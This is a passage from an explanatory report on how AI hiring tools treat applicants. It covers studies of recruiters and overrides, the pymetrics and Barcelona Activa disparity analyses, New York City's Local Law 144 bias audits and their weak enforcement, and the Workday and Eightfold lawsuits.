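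Balance improved over the 27 months in the jobs where recruiters looked at the list, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters were learning to use the list. But the AI's lists for those jobs also became more balanced, although Jobindex never retrained the algorithm. Recruiters can't have caused that by choosing better from the lists. A change in the CV database, or in which jobs recruiters used the lists for, would explain both trends.

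Jobindex has data on how candidates responded, but not on whom the employers hired. About 15% responded positively, 14% responded negatively, and the rest didn't respond. Jobs with a better gender balance didn't get fewer positive responses, so there is no sign that balance made the approaches less relevant. But a positive response only shows that the candidate was interested, so we can't tell from it whether the employer was interested too.

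Kaya works for Jobindex and was the only one of the two with access to the data. The IT University of Copenhagen lists the company as the leader of the project that helped pay for the research. The findings include an unflattering result about the company's algorithm, which makes it less likely that Jobindex shaped them, but outsiders can't check them.

The same researchers also studied how recruiters adopted the tool across 41,390 jobs over 17 months. According to a summary by NERDS, a research group at the university, ingrained habits and distrust of AI held recruiters back at first, but combining human and automated recruitment became more promising over time. Virginia's judges, by contrast, lost interest in their sentencing score, so an early evaluation can understate or overstate a tool's influence.

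### Managers who overrode a job test

The main study of what happens after hiring is older. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) uses records from a vendor of job tests and 15 companies that used its test to hire for the same kind of low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call centre jobs. Applicants filled in a long online questionnaire, and software rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the colours but could hire whomever they preferred.

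The companies introduced the test in different places at different times, so Hoffman and colleagues could compare people hired with and without it. Those hired with it stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays were valuable to these companies because new workers received weeks of paid training, and half of those who left did so within 99 days.

The researchers then measured overrides across 91,000 hires that 445 managers made from 400,000 applicants. For each hire, they counted one override for every applicant with a better colour who went unhired, then divided the manager's total by the maximum possible. For example, a manager with 10 green and 10 yellow applicants for five jobs might hire three greens and two yellows. Each yellow hire passes over the seven remaining greens, which makes 14 overrides. The maximum is 50, because hiring five yellows would pass over all ten greens five times. Her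 override rate is therefore 14/50, or 28%. The average rate in the study was 22%.

Hoffman and colleagues found that people hired by managers who overrode the test more often left sooner, even when the managers had similar applicants to choose from. If managers overrode the test only when they knew something useful about an applicant, those who did it more often should have made better hires. Overrides also weren't associated with higher output in the companies that recorded output per hour, so managers don't seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster work. Angelova and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about bail judges.

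The study's main weakness is that its records don't include job offers. If every green applicant turns a manager down and she then hires a yellow one, she appears to have overridden the test even though she followed it. Places that struggle to attract good applicants may also struggle to keep staff, which would link overrides to short stays even if the managers' judgment was sound. Hoffman and colleagues tried to limit this problem by comparing managers at the same location, but they didn't randomise who was free to override.

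Overrides in these companies shortened the average time employees stayed, while Danish recruiters who departed from the AI's ranking contacted more women. A company that banned overrides after reading Hoffman and colleagues might therefore keep its staff longer but hire fewer women, though neither set of records can show whether this would happen.

### Gaps that disappear in the total

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a single vendor, analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers screened applicants with tools from pymetrics, which assesses people by how they play a set of online games. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The models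 recommended applicants who played like the employees, and on average a model recommended 58% of applicants.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of applications from white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. The vendor's own researchers had earlier published a similar result, with no group below the four-fifths threshold. But the 0.90 ratio combines 1,746 positions, and gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. If the tool recommends 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women for another, the combined ratio is 1.0 even though each job has a ratio of 0.5.

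Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. The positions with adverse impact against Black applicants received 26% of all applications from Black applicants, partly because a significant gap is easier to detect in a position with many applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest rate, another 11,513 of their applications would have passed.

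pymetrics tries to remove group differences from every model before release, and outside researchers whose work it funded confirmed this for the seven models they inspected. The gaps appeared anyway once real people applied, perhaps because they differed from the people in the vendor's test data.

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and Bommasani and colleagues left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. They expect to have missed some adverse impact as a result. The missing answers could also distort the ratios in either direction if applicants who stated their race differed from those who didn't. The researchers had no measure of who would have done the job well, so they can't say whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well.

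Totals also hid gaps at a public agency in Spain. Barcelona Activa finds candidates for local employers through TalentClue, a vendor's search platform. An agency analyst turns the employer's requirements into search terms, reviews the profiles TalentClue returns and sends the employer a shortlist. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of the registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, so the process looked even-handed overall.

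The shortlists were less even. For full-time jobs, 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men reached the shortlist, a ratio of 0.76, while for part-time jobs the ratio was 1.03. Women were also shortlisted less often than men for jobs that paid €15,000 to €24,000 (0.79), but not for those that paid less (1.01). Nobody aged 55 or over appears in the data, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. Galdón-Clavell can't tell whether the agency failed to reach these people, excluded them, or lost their records.

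The data don't include qualifications or experience, so some of the gap between women and men may reflect differences between the candidates. They also can't show who caused the gap. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did so, what search terms they used, or whom the searches left out. The vendor didn't tell the agency or the auditor how its ranking works. Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically find out what employers do with its shortlists, so the near-equal figures for hiring come from incomplete records.

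The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no known change to the software. Shortlisting rates fell from about 18% to 9% over the same period, and a gap in percentage points tends to shrink when rates fall. But by a rough calculation, the impact ratio also rose from about 0.7 to almost 0.9, so lower rates don't explain all of the improvement. An auditor who checked only in 2017 would have reached quite different conclusions from one who checked only in 2022. Galdón-Clavell uses this to argue for continuous monitoring. The figures support her argument, although her auditing company, Eticas, has a commercial interest in promoting such monitoring.

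### The same people, rejected again

Pymetrics kept the same ID for each applicant across employers, so Bommasani and colleagues could also measure repeated rejection, which nobody had done at scale for hiring tools in real use. They counted a "do not recommend" as a rejection. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were rejected for all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%.

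The tool's design makes some of this repetition likely. Applicants play the games at most once every 330 days, and pymetrics reuses the results for every position in between, so one poor session can affect every application someone makes during that time. Employers also shared 42 of the models, though few people applied to two employers that used the same one.

But the comparison with independent decisions doesn't show that sharing a vendor caused the extra rejections. Separate employers would also repeatedly reject weaker applicants. Suppose four employers decide independently, and each rejects 20% of strong applicants and 64% of weak ones. If half the applicants are weak, each employer rejects 42% overall, and all four reject 8.5% of people, not far from the 10% that Bommasani and colleagues observed. Ability would have to vary more than this for 4% of people to be rejected all ten times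 after ten applications. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, notes that managers whose companies have the same needs may choose the same candidates.

For a comparison without a shared vendor, Bommasani and colleagues used the experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies. Applicants were repeatedly rejected about as often as they would be if the companies had decided independently. But the experimenters had made the applicants equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants to reject repeatedly. The results would look independent even if all the companies had the same preferences, which makes them weaker evidence of independence than they seem. A better comparison would follow real applicants through employers that use different vendors or no vendor.

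The researchers also asked whether the rejected people could have succeeded elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, which was possible because a model always produces the same output for the same game results. Each applicant was recommended by at least 52 models. But real people don't apply for everything, so the researchers then limited each person to positions linked to their own by shared applicants. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

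*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that an applicant rejected by one employer won't necessarily be rejected by all, even if the employers rank everyone identically. Once the first employer has hired the top candidate, the second chooses from the rest, who have each moved up a place. The argument holds for employers that hire the best person available. It applies less well to pymetrics' recommendations, because the models have a fixed pass mark, and an applicant who scores below it still fails after others find jobs.

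Bommasani and colleagues didn't see what employers did after receiving the recommendations. They assume that people without a recommendation rarely got further, which is plausible given an average of 2,400 applications per position. But a study they cite found that, with fewer applicants, 18–31% of people in the bottom half of a ranking could still reach a shortlist. Most applicants in the pymetrics data applied only once, and people who find a job stop applying, so the small group with ten applications is unlikely to be typical.

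### Why such studies are rare

No single organisation holds the whole record of a hiring decision. A vendor can see the same person's scores at many employers but usually not who got the job, while an employer knows whom it hired but not what happened to the applicants it rejected.

| Study | Source of the records | What they contain | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaya and Bogers | Recruitment agency | AI lists, CVs viewed, people contacted | Interviews and hires |
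| Galdón-Clavell | Public agency | Matches and shortlists | Search terms, ranking method, most employer decisions |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Vendor | Recommendations at 156 employers | Use by employers, hires, performance |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Vendor and 15 clients | Test results, hires, length of stay | Job offers |

Hoffman and colleagues came closest to a full record because the vendor's clients sent the vendor their personnel data, which it needed to find out which questions predicted good workers. As a condition of access, the researchers couldn't name the vendor or its clients, or say exactly what the job was. Bommasani and colleagues could name pymetrics, and their agreement didn't let the company edit or block their findings. But they had to keep information about the client companies confidential, and their access to the data ended in December 2025.

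A company that shares its records for published research also takes a legal risk. In the United States, evidence of adverse impact can be enough to start a discrimination investigation and can help a plaintiff in court, even though it doesn't prove that the employer broke the law. A company that never checks for adverse impact has no such evidence to disclose. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their own findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data or asking applicants about race.

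The companies that do cooperate are therefore unlikely to be typical. pymetrics had already published research on its own fairness, and Jobindex employed one of the researchers. Vendors less interested in fairness may have worse tools, but the published studies can't show whether they do.

Bommasani and colleagues propose two ways to get data without relying on volunteers. Government agencies could use their existing investigative powers to obtain vendors' data, and legislators could consider giving researchers a right of access. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU to give researchers access to data.

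## Published bias audits under New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* has required employers who screen applicants there with certain hiring tools to publish yearly figures on how the tools treat men, women and racial groups. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software.

### What an audit has to contain

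The law bars employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, along with the date it began using the tool. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use a tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. Applicants may ask for a different kind of assessment, but the employer can refuse unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to agree.

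The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its 2023 rule specifies the calculations. For a tool that selects or classifies people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get the impact ratio. The auditor compares groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor treats everyone who scores above the median as selected. The summary must also state how many people the calculations omit because their race or sex is unknown.

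The rule includes a worked example with 14 combined groups, five of which are shown here:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.98 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.88 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Only the last group falls below 0.8, and it has 17 members. If the employer had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so a real audit could omit this one. That avoids publishing a figure that depends on one or two people, but it means Native American applicants may never appear in an audit, however many employers reject them.

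The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that examined the public comments on the draft rules and found that industry lobbying helped to keep age and disability out.

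It is also unclear whether an audit measures the software's recommendations or the employer's decisions. The rule defines a selection rate as the share of a group that either the employer moves forward or the tool classifies. One employer's audit could count the people the software recommended, while another's could count the people a recruiter invited after seeing the recommendation. Only the second rate would include the effect of recruiters overriding the software.

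### Who decides whether a tool counts

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the rule, a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Two employers can use the same software in nearly the same way and have different duties under the law. Suppose both give a résumé score 40% of the weight in deciding who advances. The first splits the rest equally between a skills test and a phone call, so the score counts more than either and the law applies. The second gives the other 60% to the phone call, which then counts more than the score, so the law doesn't apply.

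Probably few employers have written down such weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law covers it. Most of the recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed felt that they made the decisions themselves. Someone who believes that could sincerely conclude that the law doesn't cover the software.

Other definitions narrow the law further. It covers only software in which a computer helps to choose or weight the inputs, so a filter that a person set up by hand seems to be exempt. Software that only transcribes interviews is also exempt, even if it transcribes some accents less accurately than others. The law defines a "candidate" as someone who has applied for a specific job, which leaves out people whom a recruiter finds or misses when searching a database.

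### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

Those figures don't prove widespread lawbreaking, though they may appear to. An employer with no audit on its website may not use a covered tool. It may have decided that its tool isn't covered, not have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or commissioned one, disliked the results and kept them private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders who count the employers that comply still can't tell how many break the law, because they don't know which employers it covers.

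An employer with poor audit results can also save money by not publishing them. Wright and colleagues calculate that, at $1,500 a day, an employer could owe at most $547,500 for a year without an audit. A discrimination case can cost far more. Nearly all the impact ratios the students found were above 0.8, which may mean that the tools were fair or that employers with unfair ones did not publish their audits.

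Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer, spending hundreds of hours over 18 months on employers', vendors' and auditors' websites because the city keeps no public collection. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and jobs. Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier figures were no longer available to anyone who hadn't saved them. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. They could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, though some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool.

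The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500 and contrast this with the claim that over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking systems. This comparison makes compliance look worse than the evidence supports, because the 98% is Jobscan's count of companies with a system for storing applications, and the law expressly exempts databases. Nobody knows how many of the 500 use a tool that the law covers.

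### What the 116 audits reported

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each breakdown (by sex, by race, or by both) separately, and 23% of these had a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, the tool had selected a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

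Much of the difference between the 53% and the earlier search, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, comes from counting audits instead of ratios. A full audit has up to 23 ratios. If each audit had 20, and each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will reflect real disadvantage and others will resemble the city's example of the 17 women, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how many tools discriminate.

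Auditors also calculated the ratio differently. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected group, so the ratio can't exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had used a different comparison group. That choice can change whether a tool appears to meet the four-fifths rule. If a tool selects 60% of Asian, 50% of white and 45% of Black applicants, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.75 under the city's definition, but 0.90 if the auditor compares them with white applicants.

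The data behind the ratios are a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, which the rule calls historical data. But the rule lets an auditor pool the records of several employers that use the same tool, and a reader usually can't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit.

Pooling data across employers can hide a low impact ratio at one of them. Ten employers might each assess 100 men and 100 women with the same tool. Nine select 50 men and 50 women, while the tenth, which set a different cutoff, selects 50 men and 20 women. Together they select 500 men and 470 women, so all ten can post an impact ratio of 0.94, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.4. Combined figures similarly hid gaps in the pymetrics records that Bommasani and colleagues analysed.

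Gerchick and colleagues found many identical numbers in reports from different employers, including reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. They think these reports probably repeat the same underlying analyses. The rule allows this, but a reader could mistake a single analysis for four separate pieces of evidence.

Another 16% of the reports used what the rule calls test data, meaning anything other than records of the tool in use. Auditors may use test data when there are too few records for a statistically meaningful audit. In at least one case, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores. Random scores differ between groups only by chance, so that audit contained no information about the tool. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

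For tools that score applicants, measuring the impact ratio at the median can hide disparities even when the data are perfect. An employer with 400 applicants and 20 interviews to offer would interview the top 5%. The impact ratio is often much lower at that cutoff than at the median, but the published audit would show only the ratio at the median.

The audits often omitted basic facts. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't find the date of first use, which the law requires, in 86% of the audits, or the type of job in 62%. Without version numbers, they couldn't tell whether a change between 2023 and 2024 came from new software or new applicants. Most of these audits therefore can't show whether a tool is getting worse, which a yearly audit should do.

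Companies still made large claims. One dashboard, based only on test data, marked every result green for "clear". One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", even when the race or sex of most applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed. In several audits, these people outnumbered those whose details were known. Audits leave them out of the ratios, which is harmless only if the tool treated them much like everyone else.

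Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far the missing people could move a ratio. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown race. At one extreme, all *x* belong to the group and the tool rejected every one. At the other, all *x* belong to it and the tool selected every one. The group's true selection rate must then satisfy

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

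Dividing both ends by the top group's selection rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

In a hypothetical case, an employer knows that 200 applicants belong to a group, and the tool selected 90 of them, or 45%. The top group's rate is 50%, so the audit reports a ratio of 0.90. Another 100 applicants didn't state their race. If they all belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, the group's rate is 90/300, or 30%, and the ratio is 0.60. If the tool instead selected them all, the rate is 190/300, or 63%, and the ratio is 1.27. The group could therefore be at a serious disadvantage or have a large advantage when the audit reports 0.90.

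By this method, the true values of 70% of the ratios in the audits that disclosed their missing data could be below 0.8. This is an extreme possibility, since the people who skip a question about race are unlikely to all belong to one group. Gerchick and colleagues also tried a milder assumption, that the missing people have the same racial mix as the rest, and the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 fell to 28%.

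In the invented example, if the group makes up a fifth of the applicants of known race, the milder assumption puts 20 of the 100 unknown people in it. The auditor could also narrow the range by using the employer's records of which of those 100 people the tool selected. If it selected 45 of them, the group can have gained at most 45 selections and 55 rejections, rather than 100 of either.

| What is assumed or known about the 100 people | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
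|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| 20 of them belong to the group | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| The tool selected 45 of them | 0.71 | 1.10 |

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of people who didn't give their details, which the law doesn't require. This would take almost no extra work. These ranges keep the top group's rate fixed at 50%, but some of the people who didn't give their details may belong to that group, which could change its rate too.

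### Two complaints in two years

The New York State Comptroller audited how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. In the audit, published in December 2025, the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period.

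When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. The helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts bias audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. DCI also produced the reports with identical numbers that Gerchick and colleagues found.

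A working helpline might not have produced many more complaints. An applicant who gets no notice doesn't know that software assessed her, so the employers that comply least are also the least likely to be reported.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. These violations are unproven, and one company may account for several, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. DCWP hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

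The 32 names came from lists published by researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, Gerchick's employer. DCWP therefore checked only employers that were making some effort to comply, and learned nothing about those that had posted no audit.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak because few complaints could reach the agency and its own review had missed so much. The second is more persuasive. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025), then the head of DCWP, told the City Council that the agency had received no new resources for the law and was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination. The testimony described the agency's method as an "education-first approach".

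DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

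### Changes in 2026

DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor has given the agency more money and staff, and it has set up a research and analytics division. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, warns clients to expect tougher enforcement and advises them to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plan for AI stresses enforcing existing laws.

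So far this seems to have changed little for Local Law 144. No fine under the law appears to have become public by November 2026. DCWP's *Worker Protection Metrics* breaks down 2,494 complaints from 2025 by law, including 525 about sick leave and other protected time off. It has no category for hiring tools, though another part of the agency may handle those complaints. The rule also seems unchanged since 2023. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the city's official page on the law, mentions no amendment, and DCWP still asks the public there to report employers that haven't done an audit, posted it or given notice.

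The Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* orders a study of how algorithmic tools affect municipal employees, including how the city hires them, but does not change private employers' duties. A bill from May 2026 would create an office of AI oversight inside DCWP to receive complaints and recommend enforcement. The bill had seven sponsors and had gone to a committee when Hoodline reported on it.

### The case for disclosure

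Supporters of the law reasonably expected that published audits would let job seekers avoid employers with unfair tools and give vendors a reason to improve them. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* also stressed that employers would have to account for how their tools behave "toward the actual population of job seekers", which tests before release cannot show. The law partly delivered this by creating a market for auditors and putting figures about real applicants on public websites, where there had been almost none. 53% of audits reported low ratios, so some employers did publish unflattering results. They might have been less willing to do so if the law had set a pass mark.

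But the law has not worked as a way to monitor hiring tools. Job seekers can't compare employers, because only one in twenty posts an audit and the figures may describe other companies' applicants. Researchers can't follow a tool over time, because old audits disappear and new ones don't identify the version. Wright and colleagues conclude that nobody can tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it, or made it harder to monitor.

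Weak enforcement explains only part of the problem. If every covered employer obeyed the present rule, there would be far more audits, but those audits could still pool employers' data, use the median as the cutoff and leave out people of unknown race. They also would not show how often recruiters followed the tool, whom the employer hired, or whether the people it rejected could have done the job.

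New York City let employers decide whether the law covered them and then hardly checked, so its experience doesn't prove that compulsory disclosure must fail. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool, and that the agency keep every audit on one public page. The agency could then see at once which employers had missed a yearly audit. It would still need a way to find employers that had never registered, such as asking vendors for customer lists.

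## Lawsuits, appeals and complaints

New York employers can avoid publishing an audit by deciding that the law doesn't cover their software, but a court order is harder to ignore. A lawsuit can force a vendor to hand over records it wouldn't publish voluntarily, and an appeal produces a detailed account of how a judge reached a particular sentence. Both depend on someone knowing enough to bring a case, and rejected applicants seldom do.

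### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and that every employer rejected him. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections came within hours, which leads the plaintiffs to question whether anyone read the applications. A simple filter set up by the employer, without AI, could also reject applicants that quickly.

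Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, rather than the employers, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable for its customers' rejections. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she didn't accept that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could be the employers' agent if they had delegated rejecting and advancing applicants to its software. She dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate and kept the claim of disparate impact, which is that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group.

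In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a suit that people with similar claims can choose to join. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since September 2020. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application without recommending them, and either the employer must have received that result or the software must have rejected them automatically. An applicant can therefore belong to the collective even if the recruiter never looked at the score.

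Workday had argued that nobody could belong to the collective, because its software makes no recommendations. Lin pointed to its Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In her view, someone rated "low" could count as having been denied a recommendation, but she didn't set a cutoff. Applicants whom the software screened only by the employer's own criteria don't qualify, because it then did no more than a spreadsheet would. The plaintiffs needed only plausible allegations at this stage, so the order is not a finding that the software disadvantages older people.

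The plaintiffs later added new people and claims, including sex discrimination and breaches of California law. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed, even for applicants who live and apply for jobs elsewhere. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. These state claims could become more important if federal courts come to share the Justice Department's doubts about disparate-impact liability.

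Lin also allowed a disability claim to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes the allegation that the software can reject people because of indirect signs of illness, such as employment gaps.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

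### Workday's defence and its data

Workday says it is a vendor that "made none of the decisions" in dispute and that its technology considers only job qualifications. The case now concerns Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which both measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two different companies built these features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of the 15,000.

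Workday's lawyers argue that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. A useful comparison of decisions with and without the tool would need the rejection rates for everyone who applied, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections have mostly been rejected everywhere. Suppose 1,000 older people apply to an employer with the feature on and 1,000 to an employer without it, and the employers reject 960 and 920 of them respectively. An older applicant's chance of advancing is half as high where the feature is on (4% against 8%), but if only rejected people give evidence, all of them will report rejection, whichever employer they applied to.

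The same figures are more useful as a measure of how common the tools are. Of roughly 600 employers to which these plaintiffs had applied, fewer than one in five had switched on any of the three features. This figure comes from a vendor's account of its customers' settings, not from a survey. The employers aren't a random sample, and those that hadn't switched on any of the features may have used another company's AI. But the figure is still a useful check on the surveys Claims Journal mentions, in which more than 80% of US employers use AI tools such as Workday's.

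Mobley's long run of rejections is also hard to interpret. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of an offer, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be about 1 in 2,700. But many people's chances are below average, and someone with a 2% chance per application would have a 13% probability of 100 straight rejections. His record is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show what caused the rejections.

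The Workday case could produce records like those that Bommasani and colleagues obtained from pymetrics, for a vendor that says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Workday can see which customers have enabled AI features and, if a customer consents, which score Candidate Skills Match gave an applicant. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data, except under a court order.

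The records may not include applicants' ages, the most important fact for the age claim. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could stand in for age. Workday now says that the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages and that their expert did not analyse age. If so, the age claim could fail because nobody measured the effect on older applicants, rather than because the effect was found to be small.

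Outsiders may not see much of this evidence either. Workday objected to letting applicants choose from a list of all its customers, saying this could harm its competitive position. In August 2025, HR Dive reported, Lin let Workday give a third-party administrator a list of the employers that had enabled AI features. The administrator would check whether people were eligible to join the case. The public still can't see which employers are on the list.

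### The suit against Eightfold

A newer case does not require proof of bias. In January 2026 two rejected applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the vendor Eightfold in a California state court. Towards Justice's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* relies mainly on the federal law that lets people see and correct reports about them, such as credit reports and background checks.

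Plaintiffs suing Eightfold allege that it gathered personal data on over a billion workers, scored applicants from zero to five and discarded low-ranked ones before any person saw their applications (National Law Review, *AI Hiring Under Fire*, 2026). They say it also labelled people with terms such as "team player" and "introvert" (Akin Gump, *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use*, 2026). They argue that the law treats such an assessment as a consumer report, so applicants should have received notice, given consent and had a way to dispute mistakes.

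Eightfold replies that it is a software company and doesn't compile files on applicants from outside sources or sell reports. The two sides thus disagree about where the data came from, which can be checked. The case has moved to federal court, and in April 2026 Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) describes the company's last brief on that request, from July, when the court had not yet ruled.

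The plaintiffs can't count on much help from federal regulators. According to FindLaw, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance in 2024 that supported applying the law to employers who use this kind of third-party information, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025.

A win for the plaintiffs could give applicants a right to see their Eightfold scores, though it would not show whether those scores are fair. If an applicant learned that one employer's software had given her 1.5 out of 5 and another's had given her 4 for a similar job, she would have evidence that rejected applicants almost never get now.

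### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

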